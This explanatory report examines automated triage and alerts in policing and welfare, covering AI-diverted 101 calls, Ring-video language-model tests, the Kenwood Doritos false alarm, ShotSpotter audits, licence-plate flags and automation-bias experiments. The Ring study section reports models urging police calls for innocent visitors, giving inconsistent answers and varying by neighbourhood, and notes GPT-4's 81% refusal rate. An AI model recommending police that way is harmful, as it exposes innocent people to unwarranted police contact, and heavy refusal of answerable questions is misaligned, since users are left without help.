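The government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* reports that the pilots successfully diverted complaints about noise, fly-tipping and minor road accidents. The man with the noisy neighbour is a hard case for this design. He says he wants to report noise, and he accepts the system's offer to send him to the council because it has understood his request correctly. The system will then detect any danger only if its safety questions cover what he has heard through the ceiling.

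The government says its safeguards ensure that nobody who needs the police is ever accidentally diverted, but its announcement gives no error rate. This is a very strong claim for a service that receives about 16 million calls a year that belong with the police. Misdirecting one in a thousand of them would send 16,000 callers a year to the wrong place. Councils and other agencies could help to measure the error rate by recording every diverted call that they have to send back.

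West Midlands Police tested a voice assistant called Andi-Esra for two months from December 2023. It normally took 10% of the force's non-emergency calls, or up to half when staff were short. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2023/2024 Police STAR Fund*, it answered 17,343 calls and completed 5,573 of them as intended, for example by giving advice or taking a request for an update on a crime. It also escalated 797 vulnerable callers to a human operator, including in cases of domestic violence, missing children and suicide risk.

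The 797 were about 5% of the calls. Safety depends on how many vulnerable callers were among the other 16,546. If 1% of those callers were vulnerable, the assistant missed about 165 people and caught 83% of those it should have. If 5% were, it missed about 827 and caught fewer than half. The force could estimate that share by having staff listen to a random 1,000 of the remaining calls.

American emergency centres are adopting similar assistants. In Fairfax County, Virginia, staff handle about 3,000 calls a day. About 60% are not emergencies, and software now takes many of these. According to Police1, an American trade site, the assistant transfers the caller to a person if it detects an emergency. Otherwise it passes the details to the appropriate service, such as animal control, the roads department or a homelessness team.

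When software answers the non-emergency line, a caller with an emergency reaches a person only if the software recognises the emergency or the caller asks for a person. The emergency should be easy to recognise if the caller says "he's got a knife". A stroke is much harder to recognise when the caller thinks her father is just tired and confused. An experienced call handler might miss it too, so a fair test would give the same difficult calls to both the software and call handlers.

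Shorter queues are a safety benefit, since callers who give up waiting get no help. But before-and-after figures can give software too much credit. eWeek's *How AI Is Reshaping Police Call Handling in the UK* reports that Staffordshire Police cut its average 101 waiting time from 7.1 to 3.3 minutes in the year before it decided to use AI, while the share of callers giving up fell from 29.2% to 18.7%. If the force then introduced an AI assistant and waits kept falling at the same rate, the assistant might have contributed nothing.

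### Police officers or a health team

A correctly graded call can still get the wrong responder. If someone is hallucinating and throwing plates at the wall, a nurse who arrives within 40 minutes may help more than a police officer who arrives within 15. Under Right Care, Right Person, a scheme coordinated by the College of Policing, British police forces work with health and social services to decide which agency should help a vulnerable person. In the West Midlands, staff who decide that police need not attend should consider referring the caller elsewhere.

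Some of the best evidence on sending responders other than police comes from Denver. From June to November 2020, the city's STAR programme sent a mental-health clinician and a paramedic, without police, to some emergency calls in eight of its 36 police precincts. Call takers looked for calls about problems such as intoxication, trespassing or concern for someone's welfare, with no sign of weapons, violence or a serious medical need. Police officers could also ask for the team. It attended 748 incidents over the six months.

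In *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises reduced crime* (2022), the Stanford researchers Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne compared the change in crime reports in those eight precincts with the change elsewhere in the city. Reports of the minor offences that the programme targeted fell by 34%, and the researchers found no detectable effect on more serious crime. They estimate nearly 1,400 fewer offences.

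That is almost two offences for each incident the team attended. This is partly because clinicians do not report people for trespassing, so some of the same behaviour left no crime record. But reports also fell when the team was off duty, which suggests that it prevented some later incidents. The size of the effect is uncertain because the city did not choose the precincts at random and 2020 was an unusual year. Even if the behaviour did not become less common, fewer people in a mental-health crisis would have acquired a criminal record.

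In Denver, people rather than an algorithm chose which calls went to a health team. New York's B-HEARD programme also relies on call takers, who send health workers to mental-health calls unless they hear of a weapon or an immediate risk of violence. There seems to be no published trial in which software chose whether to send the police or a health team.

Triage software would be difficult to train on past dispatch decisions. Denver's records from before it had a health team would show police at nearly every mental-health call, and a model trained on them would keep sending police. Later records are better, but they have the problem of selective labels, because they contain little evidence of whether the team could also have handled riskier calls well.

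Calls wrongly sent to police are also harder to count than calls wrongly sent to a health team. A health team that finds a man with a knife calls for police, so the radio log records the mistake, but when two officers spend an hour with a man who needed a nurse, the log records only that police attended. A city that looks only at calls wrongly sent to the health team will keep narrowing the list of calls it gives that team, and will appear to be getting safer.

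Researchers can learn more by keeping the method of choosing calls the same and varying the response. A College of Policing trial does this with non-emergency domestic-abuse calls in the West Midlands and West Yorkshire. Staff use THRIVE, among other criteria, to decide which victims could safely speak to an officer by video, and the trial compares video calls with the usual response. It aims to include 1,450 cases in the West Midlands and 784 in West Yorkshire. The same design would work for comparing police and health teams, at least on calls where either seems safe.

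### Language models asked whether to call the police

Software could also influence whether anyone calls the police. A doorbell camera with a language model might prompt its owner to call the police or alert them directly, as gunshot sensors do. Amazon, which makes Ring doorbell cameras, has said it is exploring generative AI for its home-security products.

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested three language models on 928 Ring videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared online in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home. Paid annotators labelled what the person was doing, and 39% of the videos showed a theft or an attempted or actual break-in. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames from a video and asked either whether a crime was happening or whether someone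 should call the police. They asked each question three times.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to a crime happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| "Yes" to calling the police, all videos | 20% | About 45% | About 45% |
| "Yes" to calling the police, videos with no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question. Its answers to that question therefore cover only 257 of the videos.

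Jain and colleagues call the mismatch between the first two rows "norm inconsistency". In one video, a man stood at a door looking at papers. GPT-4 reported no sign of a crime in answer to the first question, but in answer to the second it recommended calling the police because he might be going through someone else's mail. The annotators thought he was waiting for someone to open the door.

The two answers do not strictly contradict each other. People call the police about things that are not crimes, such as a lost child, and a cautious neighbour might want an officer to check on a stranger. The more serious problem is that a police force that acted on Claude's recommendations would do hardly better at finding crimes than if it picked videos at random. In mostly white neighbourhoods, Claude recommended calling the police for 48% of videos with a crime and 42% of those without. In neighbourhoods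 where most residents were not white, the figure was about 45% for both.

The models' recommendations also depended on different factors. Gemini was about as likely to recommend the police for someone who came to the door and left straight away as for someone breaking in. But all three models were much more likely to recommend the police at night. GPT-4 and Claude gave different kinds of answer for 77% of videos, so a household's chance of a police visit would depend heavily on which company made its camera.

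#### Differences between neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood seemed to affect the models' recommendations even though the prompts did not mention where the video came from. After accounting for the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and local incomes and house prices, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents. The difference was roughly 3 percentage points for GPT-4 for every 10-point increase in the white share of the population, and about half that for Gemini. Claude's difference was smaller and not statistically significant. None of the models was more likely to recommend calling the police when the person had darker skin.

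The unadjusted figures are less clear. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (65%) than in the others (52%), which could mean that residents of the others are under-protected rather than over-policed. When a video showed no crime, no model's rate of recommending the police differed significantly between the two kinds of neighbourhood. The study is therefore good evidence that something about the surroundings affected the answers, but weaker evidence that innocent people in minority neighbourhoods would get more police visits.

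The study also did not compare the models with people. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call the police as often as Gemini and Claude recommended when no crime was visible, but they did not test this. People had chosen to post these videos, often because something worried them, and the prompts described an "unfamiliar person". Both could have made the models' answers more suspicious than they would be for ordinary footage.

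All three models are now badly out of date, and newer ones may be much better at recognising a theft from a few still frames. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of research on such errors, still uses the GPT-4 example from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full test with current models. A repeat would be fairly cheap and could improve on the original by offering more choices. The original prompt asked for a yes or no on whether to call the police, with a reason, and Claude hedged in 44% of its answers. In some cases the sensible advice might have been to speak to the visitor through the doorbell or ring a health team.

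## Automated alerts and the human check before police act

When a microphone picks up a bang or a camera picks out something shaped like a gun, there is no caller to ask for more detail. Agencies that use such sensors therefore usually have a person check each alert before police set off. The reviewer has a still image, a short video or a recording, and must quickly confirm or cancel the alert.

At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false alert within about two minutes. Armed police came anyway.

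### How police came to Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County's schools began using Omnilert, software that searches images from existing security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos, and the software flagged a possible gun.

Two groups of people check an Omnilert alert. The company's staff looked at this one first and thought the image closely resembled a gun. They passed it on within seconds, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The second group, the school district's safety department, validates or cancels alerts and contacts the police only about those it validates. Principals and other staff also receive alerts, but only for their information.

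The dispatch time below comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The other times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
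| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Some later coverage, including CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline has it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

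#### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. The alert had gone to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to a video, then paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she spoke to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

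The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation. According to the official account, she did not know about it. The court has not decided which version is correct.

The reviewers' decision bound only the people who were waiting for it. Because they cancelled the alert, the safety department did not call the police, but the principal had the image and could reach an officer herself. The district expects principals to raise concerns with the safety department, but the software did not require her to.

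The report also changed as it passed from person to person. It began as a software alert about an image, which three people had checked and rejected. It reached the first officer as a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's account. The students allege that officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. An officer who knew the report came from software and that a police sergeant had already dismissed it would have had good reason to approach the boys differently.

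The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had attended the original training because the district provided no attendance logs. More training should help, but it still relies on a worried principal remembering the procedure. Omnilert now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district could get closer to that by having the software replace the image with a cancellation notice, so anyone who opened an old link would see the notice first.

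That would not help once the police had a copy of the alert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of alert notifications when police become involved. The police dispatcher therefore also needs a way to check whether an alert is still active before sending cars.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, since the software looks for moving objects and does not consider race. But software can make more mistakes about one group than another without using race as an input, so this does not rule out bias. A better test would compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races who are holding similar things. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white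 students, which no test of the software could show.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The students' lawyer claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false alerts a day. This is one side's figure in a lawsuit, but it is consistent with the inspector general's count of thousands of alerts since 2023. The district says it has over 7,000 cameras. If 7,000 cameras run all day and produce 12 false alerts, each camera averages one false alert about every 14,000 hours, or 19 months.

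Suppose a real gun comes into view five times a year across all the schools, and the software detects it 90% of the time. It then produces 4.5 true alerts a year on average, against 12 × 365 = 4,380 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

4.5 / (4.5 + 4,380) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. For half the alerts to be real, each camera could make only one false alert every 1,560 years or so. No plausible improvement in the software would achieve this, because the cameras watch for so many hours in which there is no gun to find.

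If reviewers cancel 99% of the false alerts and confirm 95% of the real ones, about 44 false alerts and four real ones would reach the police each year. Officers would go out about once a week instead of 12 times a day. But only about 9% of those trips would involve a gun, so an officer responding to a confirmed alert would still usually find something harmless.

Reviewers would see a true alert about once every 81 days, after nearly a thousand false ones. People who have cancelled that many alerts in a row may well start cancelling by habit, so expecting reviewers to confirm 95% of real guns could be optimistic.

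The Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's alerts required a call to the police. If other alerts have similar ratings, the rating cannot be the probability that the object is a gun, and a reviewer who read it that way would greatly overestimate that probability.

In their complaint, the students interpret the inspector general's figure to mean that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That interpretation goes slightly too far, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct even though nobody would need to call the police about it.

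A district could make the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more guns. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real one is the worst outcome. But accepting many false alerts does not guarantee that the system will catch a real threat. Omnilert's software did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

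### What audits found about gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells, uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire. The company checks each sound before alerting the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers alerts from the 17 months to the end of May 2021. The company had confirmed every alert as probable gunfire, and the police went to every location.

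| Chicago alerts | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the company and sent to police | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded an outcome | 41,830 | 83% |
| Police found evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Linked to a documented investigatory stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |

The share of alerts with evidence of a gun crime rises to 10.9% if one counts only those with a recorded outcome. Either number is a minimum for the share that were really gunfire, because someone can fire into the air and drive off, and officers who search a dark street ten minutes later may not find the cartridge case.

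This also means the audit cannot show how often the company's reviewers were wrong. Reviewers decide whether a recording sounds like a gunshot, but officers need to know whether anyone is hurt and whether the shooter is still there, and the recording gives them little help with either. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* quotes the inspector general's concern that the technology sends officers "into potentially dangerous situations with little information".

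Alerts may also affect how officers treat people when no alert is active. The inspector general found evidence that ShotSpotter had changed how some officers interacted with residents in places with frequent alerts. If officers become more suspicious of everyone on those streets, false alerts do harm beyond the time officers spend responding to them. A single response can also be deadly. In March 2021, an alert led to the fatal police shooting of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to the Pulitzer Center.

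New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reports that only 13% of alerts were confirmed shootings, with monthly figures between 8% and 20%. Officers spent about 20 minutes on an alert they judged unfounded and half an hour on one they could not confirm, according to Audacy's *NYC surveillance tech on shootings gives false alarms 87% of time*. The auditors counted 7,262 such alerts in the months they reviewed, so responding to them took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 hours even if only one car went to each.

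SoundThinking replied that the audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. The company is right that requiring a confirmed shooting is a stricter test than requiring real gunfire. A city might also accept many wasted trips if officers sometimes reach a wounded person whom nobody has reported. But the city needs to count those people and show that the alert got help to them sooner. The comptroller's office found that the police had substantially overstated how much time ShotSpotter saved.

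The company's contract may explain part of the result. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the performance standard focused on missed gunfire and did not measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. ShotSpotter usually met its targets. Under such a contract, a reviewer has little reason to reject an uncertain sound, because missed shootings count against the company but false alerts, such as those set off by a car backfiring, do not.

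The auditors recommended that the police evaluate ShotSpotter's performance more thoroughly before renewing the contract. The New York City Comptroller's later statement, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, criticises the same incentive, although the office returned the renewal for procedural reasons. A new contract could limit false alerts as well as missed shootings. To enforce these limits, the police could fire test shots at known times and places, mix the recordings with those of fireworks and backfires, and see which ones the reviewers confirm as gunfire.

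### Alerts about what pupils write

Some schools use software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of self-harm or violence. Suppose a girl writes a story about a shooting for her English homework, and the software flags it. A school counsellor can ask the English teacher about the assignment and talk to the girl the next day. A police officer who comes to her home that night knows only that software flagged her for writing about a shooting.

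The base-rate problem also applies here, since pupils write a great deal and very little of it is a real threat. A counsellor also has more ways to respond if the girl does need help. But pupils use their accounts at night and at weekends, when counsellors are usually off duty. A district then has to pay someone to read alerts out of hours, leave the alerts until morning, or send them to the police. At Kenwood, the resource officer called the precinct because the school day was over.

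### Traffic stops that begin with a flag

Police sometimes act on an alert without checking whether it is right. The US Border Patrol has hidden licence-plate readers along roads, some inside orange construction barrels. An algorithm flags vehicles as suspicious based on their origin, destination and route, according to The Independent's *Privacy activists call on California to remove covert license plate readers*, which summarises an Associated Press investigation. Short trips to the border region seem to attract particular attention. Federal agents sometimes tell local police about a flagged vehicle, and the police then stop it for speeding or a bad lane change.

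A local officer who receives such a tip does not have to decide whether it is reliable. The Supreme Court allows police to use a minor traffic violation as a pretext for a stop, a rule that the Cato Institute's *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* criticizes. The officer can follow the car until the driver drifts over a line. She then has a legal reason to stop him that doesn't depend on the tip, and her report does not have to mention the tip.

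The reviewer at Kenwood had to decide whether the object was a gun, which was also what the software was trying to detect. The officer behind the car, however, is checking whether the driver crossed a line on the road, which determines whether the stop goes ahead but has no bearing on whether the driver is smuggling drugs.

#### The stop of Alek Schott

In March 2022, Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, drove from the Houston area to South Texas for a product demonstration and returned the same day. STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026) recounts the case from court records. Someone associated with a law-enforcement intelligence centre in Laredo described his journey in a tip as a "one-day turnaround", a pattern that officers sometimes link to trafficking. The tip added that he had travelled with a woman, who was in fact a business contact, and dropped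 her at a hotel.

Joel Babb, a deputy in the Bexar County sheriff's office, received the tip in a WhatsApp group from someone he knew only as "Kiki". He stopped Schott's pickup, saying it had drifted over the line at the edge of the road. Deputies detained Schott for 76 minutes and searched the truck after a drug dog alerted, but found nothing illegal.

Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted onto the shoulder. In September 2026, a federal jury found that the county had violated his rights by stopping him, keeping him too long and searching his truck. It awarded him the $76 he had asked for, at a rate of a dollar a minute.

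It is unclear how far an algorithm, rather than a person in Laredo, picked Schott out. But several people handled the tip, and apparently none of them tried to find out why he had made the trip. If he had touched the line, the initial stop would probably have been lawful, but the suspicion would have been just as weak. The verdict does not make licence-plate readers unconstitutional.

To hold the county liable, Schott had to show the jury that the county's own policy or custom, not just one deputy's conduct, caused the violation, according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice say the practice lasted four years and affected thousands of drivers. They plan to ask the court to stop the county from using unsupported traffic stops to conduct warrantless searches.

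#### When the police do find something

In Montana, highway police stopped Kyle Olson and told him something was partly blocking his number plate. They found cannabis, and he faced charges including driving under the influence. A government document later showed that police had actually stopped him because of a tip from a Border Patrol analyst, who had looked at his financial activity and criminal history. The journalist Joseph Cox, who broke the story, accepts in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that many people will think the system worked.

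Judging whether an automated flag helps police find drugs requires records of the searches that found nothing. Suppose police stop and search 200 flagged drivers and find drugs in ten cars, a rate of 5%. That rate means little without the rate for similar drivers who have no flag. If that is also 5%, the flag adds nothing. Searches that find drugs lead to charges and court documents, but most of those that find nothing disappear from the records. If the other 190 stops appear only as warnings about lanes and number plates, nobody can calculate even the rate for flagged drivers.

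According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Is DHS's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team (PITT)?*, the Border Patrol will not discuss its data sources or targeting criteria, but says its work complies with the law and with privacy protections. Officers may not know these details either. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes an immigration officer who testified about a raid based on a lead from ELITE, software that maps where possible deportation targets live. He did not know what data had produced the recommendation, so he could not have judged whether it was sound.

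A human check can clear up a misleading alert. In September 2025, an officer stopped Grace Knowles as she drove from Virginia to Florida, supposedly for spending too long in the left lane. According to her account in Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive*, he asked whether she could prove she had recently been to New Orleans, where the system had no record of her car. She showed him a museum pamphlet. He then said he was an FBI agent and that her travel pattern had triggered a flag. The apparent inconsistency was only a gap in the camera records, and he needed to ask her about the trip to find that out.

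It would be better to make such checks before the stop, where possible. An analyst could look for an ordinary explanation, such as a driver's job, before passing a name to local police. Officers could also record every tip before acting on it, and the result of the stop afterward. That would let a police force compare flagged and unflagged drivers, and let a court see why an officer was following the car. The need for such records is growing because the Border Patrol is no longer the only source of these flags. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, reports that Flock, a private company with a nationwide network of plate readers, now offers to identify suspicious movement patterns for the police forces that use its cameras.

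## When people follow, override or misuse a score

Officials who know where a score comes from, unlike the immigration officer with the ELITE lead, can still misuse it. Some trust it too much, and others ignore it when it is right.

### Ways that oversight can fail

Suppose the hotline's software gives a low score to the report about the six-year-old with a bruise because his family has no history with the agency. A call handler who closes the report without considering the bruise shows automation bias. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two forms of this bias. In a commission error, someone follows the system without considering evidence against it, as the call handler does here. In an omission error, someone fails to notice the system's mistake.

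Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what the user already believes. A call handler might accept a high score for a family on a poor estate and dismiss the same score for a doctor's family. This is hard to detect because she overrides the score fairly often, so she seems to be using her judgement.

Staff can also ignore advice that would have helped them. People tend to be less tolerant of mistakes by algorithms than of mistakes by other people, so one obvious error may lead a team to distrust a score that is usually right. Staff may also override scores more harshly for some groups, for example by sending social workers to low-scoring Black families more often than to low-scoring white ones.

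Finally, staff may follow a score defensively, because departing from it is riskier for them. A supervisor may be sure that a visit is pointless, but if she cancels it and the child is later hurt, the file will show that she overrode the score.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, training that warns staff about the software's errors might reduce automation bias but also lead them to ignore good advice.

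### Do officials defer to the computer?

Experiments with officials have found less automation bias than one might expect. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

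In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result may not last.

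These experiments compare an algorithm's advice with an expert's, so they will not detect automation bias if people follow both too readily.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers a more familiar task. In an online survey, officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to go to cut off the offender's escape. A mock AI system randomly recommended either the place officers were likely to prefer, based on earlier interviews, or the other one. For the robbery, the preferred place was near the motorway, because robbers of cash machines usually flee in fast cars. The system explained its recommendation to only some of the officers.

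Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, giving 294 ratings. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted their professional judgement and 4.9 when it did not (p = 0.003). Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Officers' trust in the unexpected recommendations was still above the middle of the scale, and only about 0.4 points lower than their trust in the expected ones. The experiment also did not establish which place was right. If robbers really do take the motorway, it is sensible for an officer to trust the motorway recommendation more. The analysis left out a group that got no recommendation, so it cannot show how often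 the advice changed an officer's choice.

The Dutch experiments still suggest that an officer is less likely to catch a bad recommendation when it matches his prejudices than when it conflicts with his experience.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found a similar pattern in interviews with front-line public officials about how they used algorithmic tools. The most common response was to combine the tool with their own judgement, followed by ignoring it, and deference was rare. But the interviews may understate deference, because few people would describe themselves as blindly following a computer and some may do it without noticing.

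### Harsher predictions for Black defendants

The *Disparate Interactions* experiment tested lay people instead of officials. Green and Chen recruited 554 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and gave a probability for each, in steps of 10%. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score with an AUC of 0.67, similar to the scores American courts use.

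Participants earned more for accurate predictions. If p is the prediction as a fraction, and y is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not, the reward was proportional to

1 − (p − y)²

For a defendant who caused no trouble, a prediction of 0% earned the full amount, 50% earned three-quarters and 100% earned nothing. This rule gives people a reason to report what they really think.

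The participants made 13,850 predictions. Those who saw the score were less accurate than the score, so they would have earned more by copying it. People who were more confident in their predictions tended to do worse.

To measure how much the score affected people, Green and Chen compared the average prediction for each defendant with the score (t) and without it (c). If r is the score, its influence is

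(t − c) / (r − c)

A score's influence is how far it moves people's estimates towards it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. If people estimate a 40% risk without the score and 50% after seeing a score of 60%, the influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's estimates without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to depart from the score towards a higher risk when the defendant was Black. The way people use a score can therefore lead to unequal decisions even if the score treats two groups equally.

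This was a hard test for the participants, though. The profiles contained the five facts the software used, such as age and previous arrests, and added only the defendant's race and gender, which participants should probably not have used. A call handler who has just listened to a frightened child is in a much better position to improve on a score.

Green and Chen's second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added decisions about loans and tested several ways of presenting the score or organising the task. Almost all of them made predictions more accurate. But none led participants to rely more on the score when it was more accurate, and none eliminated racial bias.

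Judges may also respond to risk scores differently depending on a defendant's race. Green and Chen cite research which found that judges in Broward County, Florida, punished Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. Kentucky has required a risk score in pretrial decisions since 2011. One analysis there found no effect on racial disparities, and another found that they grew.

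### When staff protect themselves

Kentucky's judges also ignored most of the advice to release people. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. According to the research that Green and Chen describe, the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges in Virginia also overrode many recommendations for release.

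One possible reason is that a judge may be named in the newspaper if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have done nothing. She is therefore safest if she follows the tool when it advises detention and overrides it when it advises release. The release figures alone do not prove that judges reasoned this way, since the judges may have had information the tool lacked or disagreed with the policy.

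In child protection, fear of blame can lead supervisors to keep every visit that the software schedules. Suppose 100 scheduled visits would achieve nothing, and the child in each family has a 2% chance of serious harm. About two of these children will come to harm whether or not the supervisor cancels the visits. If she cancels them, those children's files will show that she overruled the software. If she lets them go ahead, nobody will blame her, but the agency will have used 100 visits that could have helped other children.

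Allegheny's screeners reported pressure to follow the score. An agency can reduce that pressure by judging an override on what the supervisor knew at the time, not on what happened to the child afterwards. It also needs to examine bad outcomes in cases where staff followed the score, because otherwise following it will always be the safer choice for them.

A score can also change what officials are trying to achieve. Many policy decisions require balancing risk against other goals, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. A social worker who sees a risk score may think more about danger and less about a family's privacy. Her decisions could then get worse even as her predictions became more accurate.

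### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. The paper reports results in standard deviations so that studies with different measures can be compared.

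On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most police and welfare triage.

The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together outperformed both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better. Two tasks from one study, both with the same design, show this pattern.

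| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, participants could barely tell real reviews from fake ones, so they had little basis for deciding when to reject the AI's answer.

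An agency that must keep a person in charge cannot use the AI alone, however well it performs. The relevant comparison for that agency is between staff using the AI and staff working without it, and the average result is encouraging. An agency that is free to choose should first find out whether its staff or its software gets better outcomes alone.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain. They also excluded simple predictive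 models, so this update provides little direct evidence about risk scores.

### How far laboratory results carry over

The first meta-analysis found that explaining the AI's output did not significantly change the results, while the second found that people improved more when the output was explained. The second also found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. If this holds for risk scores, experiments such as Green and Chen's may underestimate how much trained staff would benefit.

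It is also hard to show in a laboratory that someone made a bad decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers have been imprecise about what an experiment needs before they can conclude from it that decisions are flawed. In an earlier blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman wrote that many experiments define the task too loosely to be very informative. To call a decision wrong, a researcher has to specify the available choices, the value of each outcome and what the participant could have known. The *Disparate Interactions* experiment did well on the value of outcomes, because participants knew how they would earn their reward. The Dutch police experiment did not define how bad a wrong choice would be.

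Few trials have studied officials making real decisions. The most useful for triage is the Colorado trial, which included about 170 social workers. *Better Together?* notes that an earlier real-world trial by Imai and colleagues covered only one judge.

Laboratory experiments can show that a failure is possible and isolate its cause. They are a poor guide to how often it happens in a given agency, so the agency has to measure that itself. Its staff have more information than the participants in an experiment, but also more cases and more to lose.

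### How to judge overrides

Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 high-scoring reports, and each report leads to a visit by default. Supervisors in each agency cancel 50 visits, so both agencies have an override rate of 5%, the same as the widely quoted figure for VioGén.

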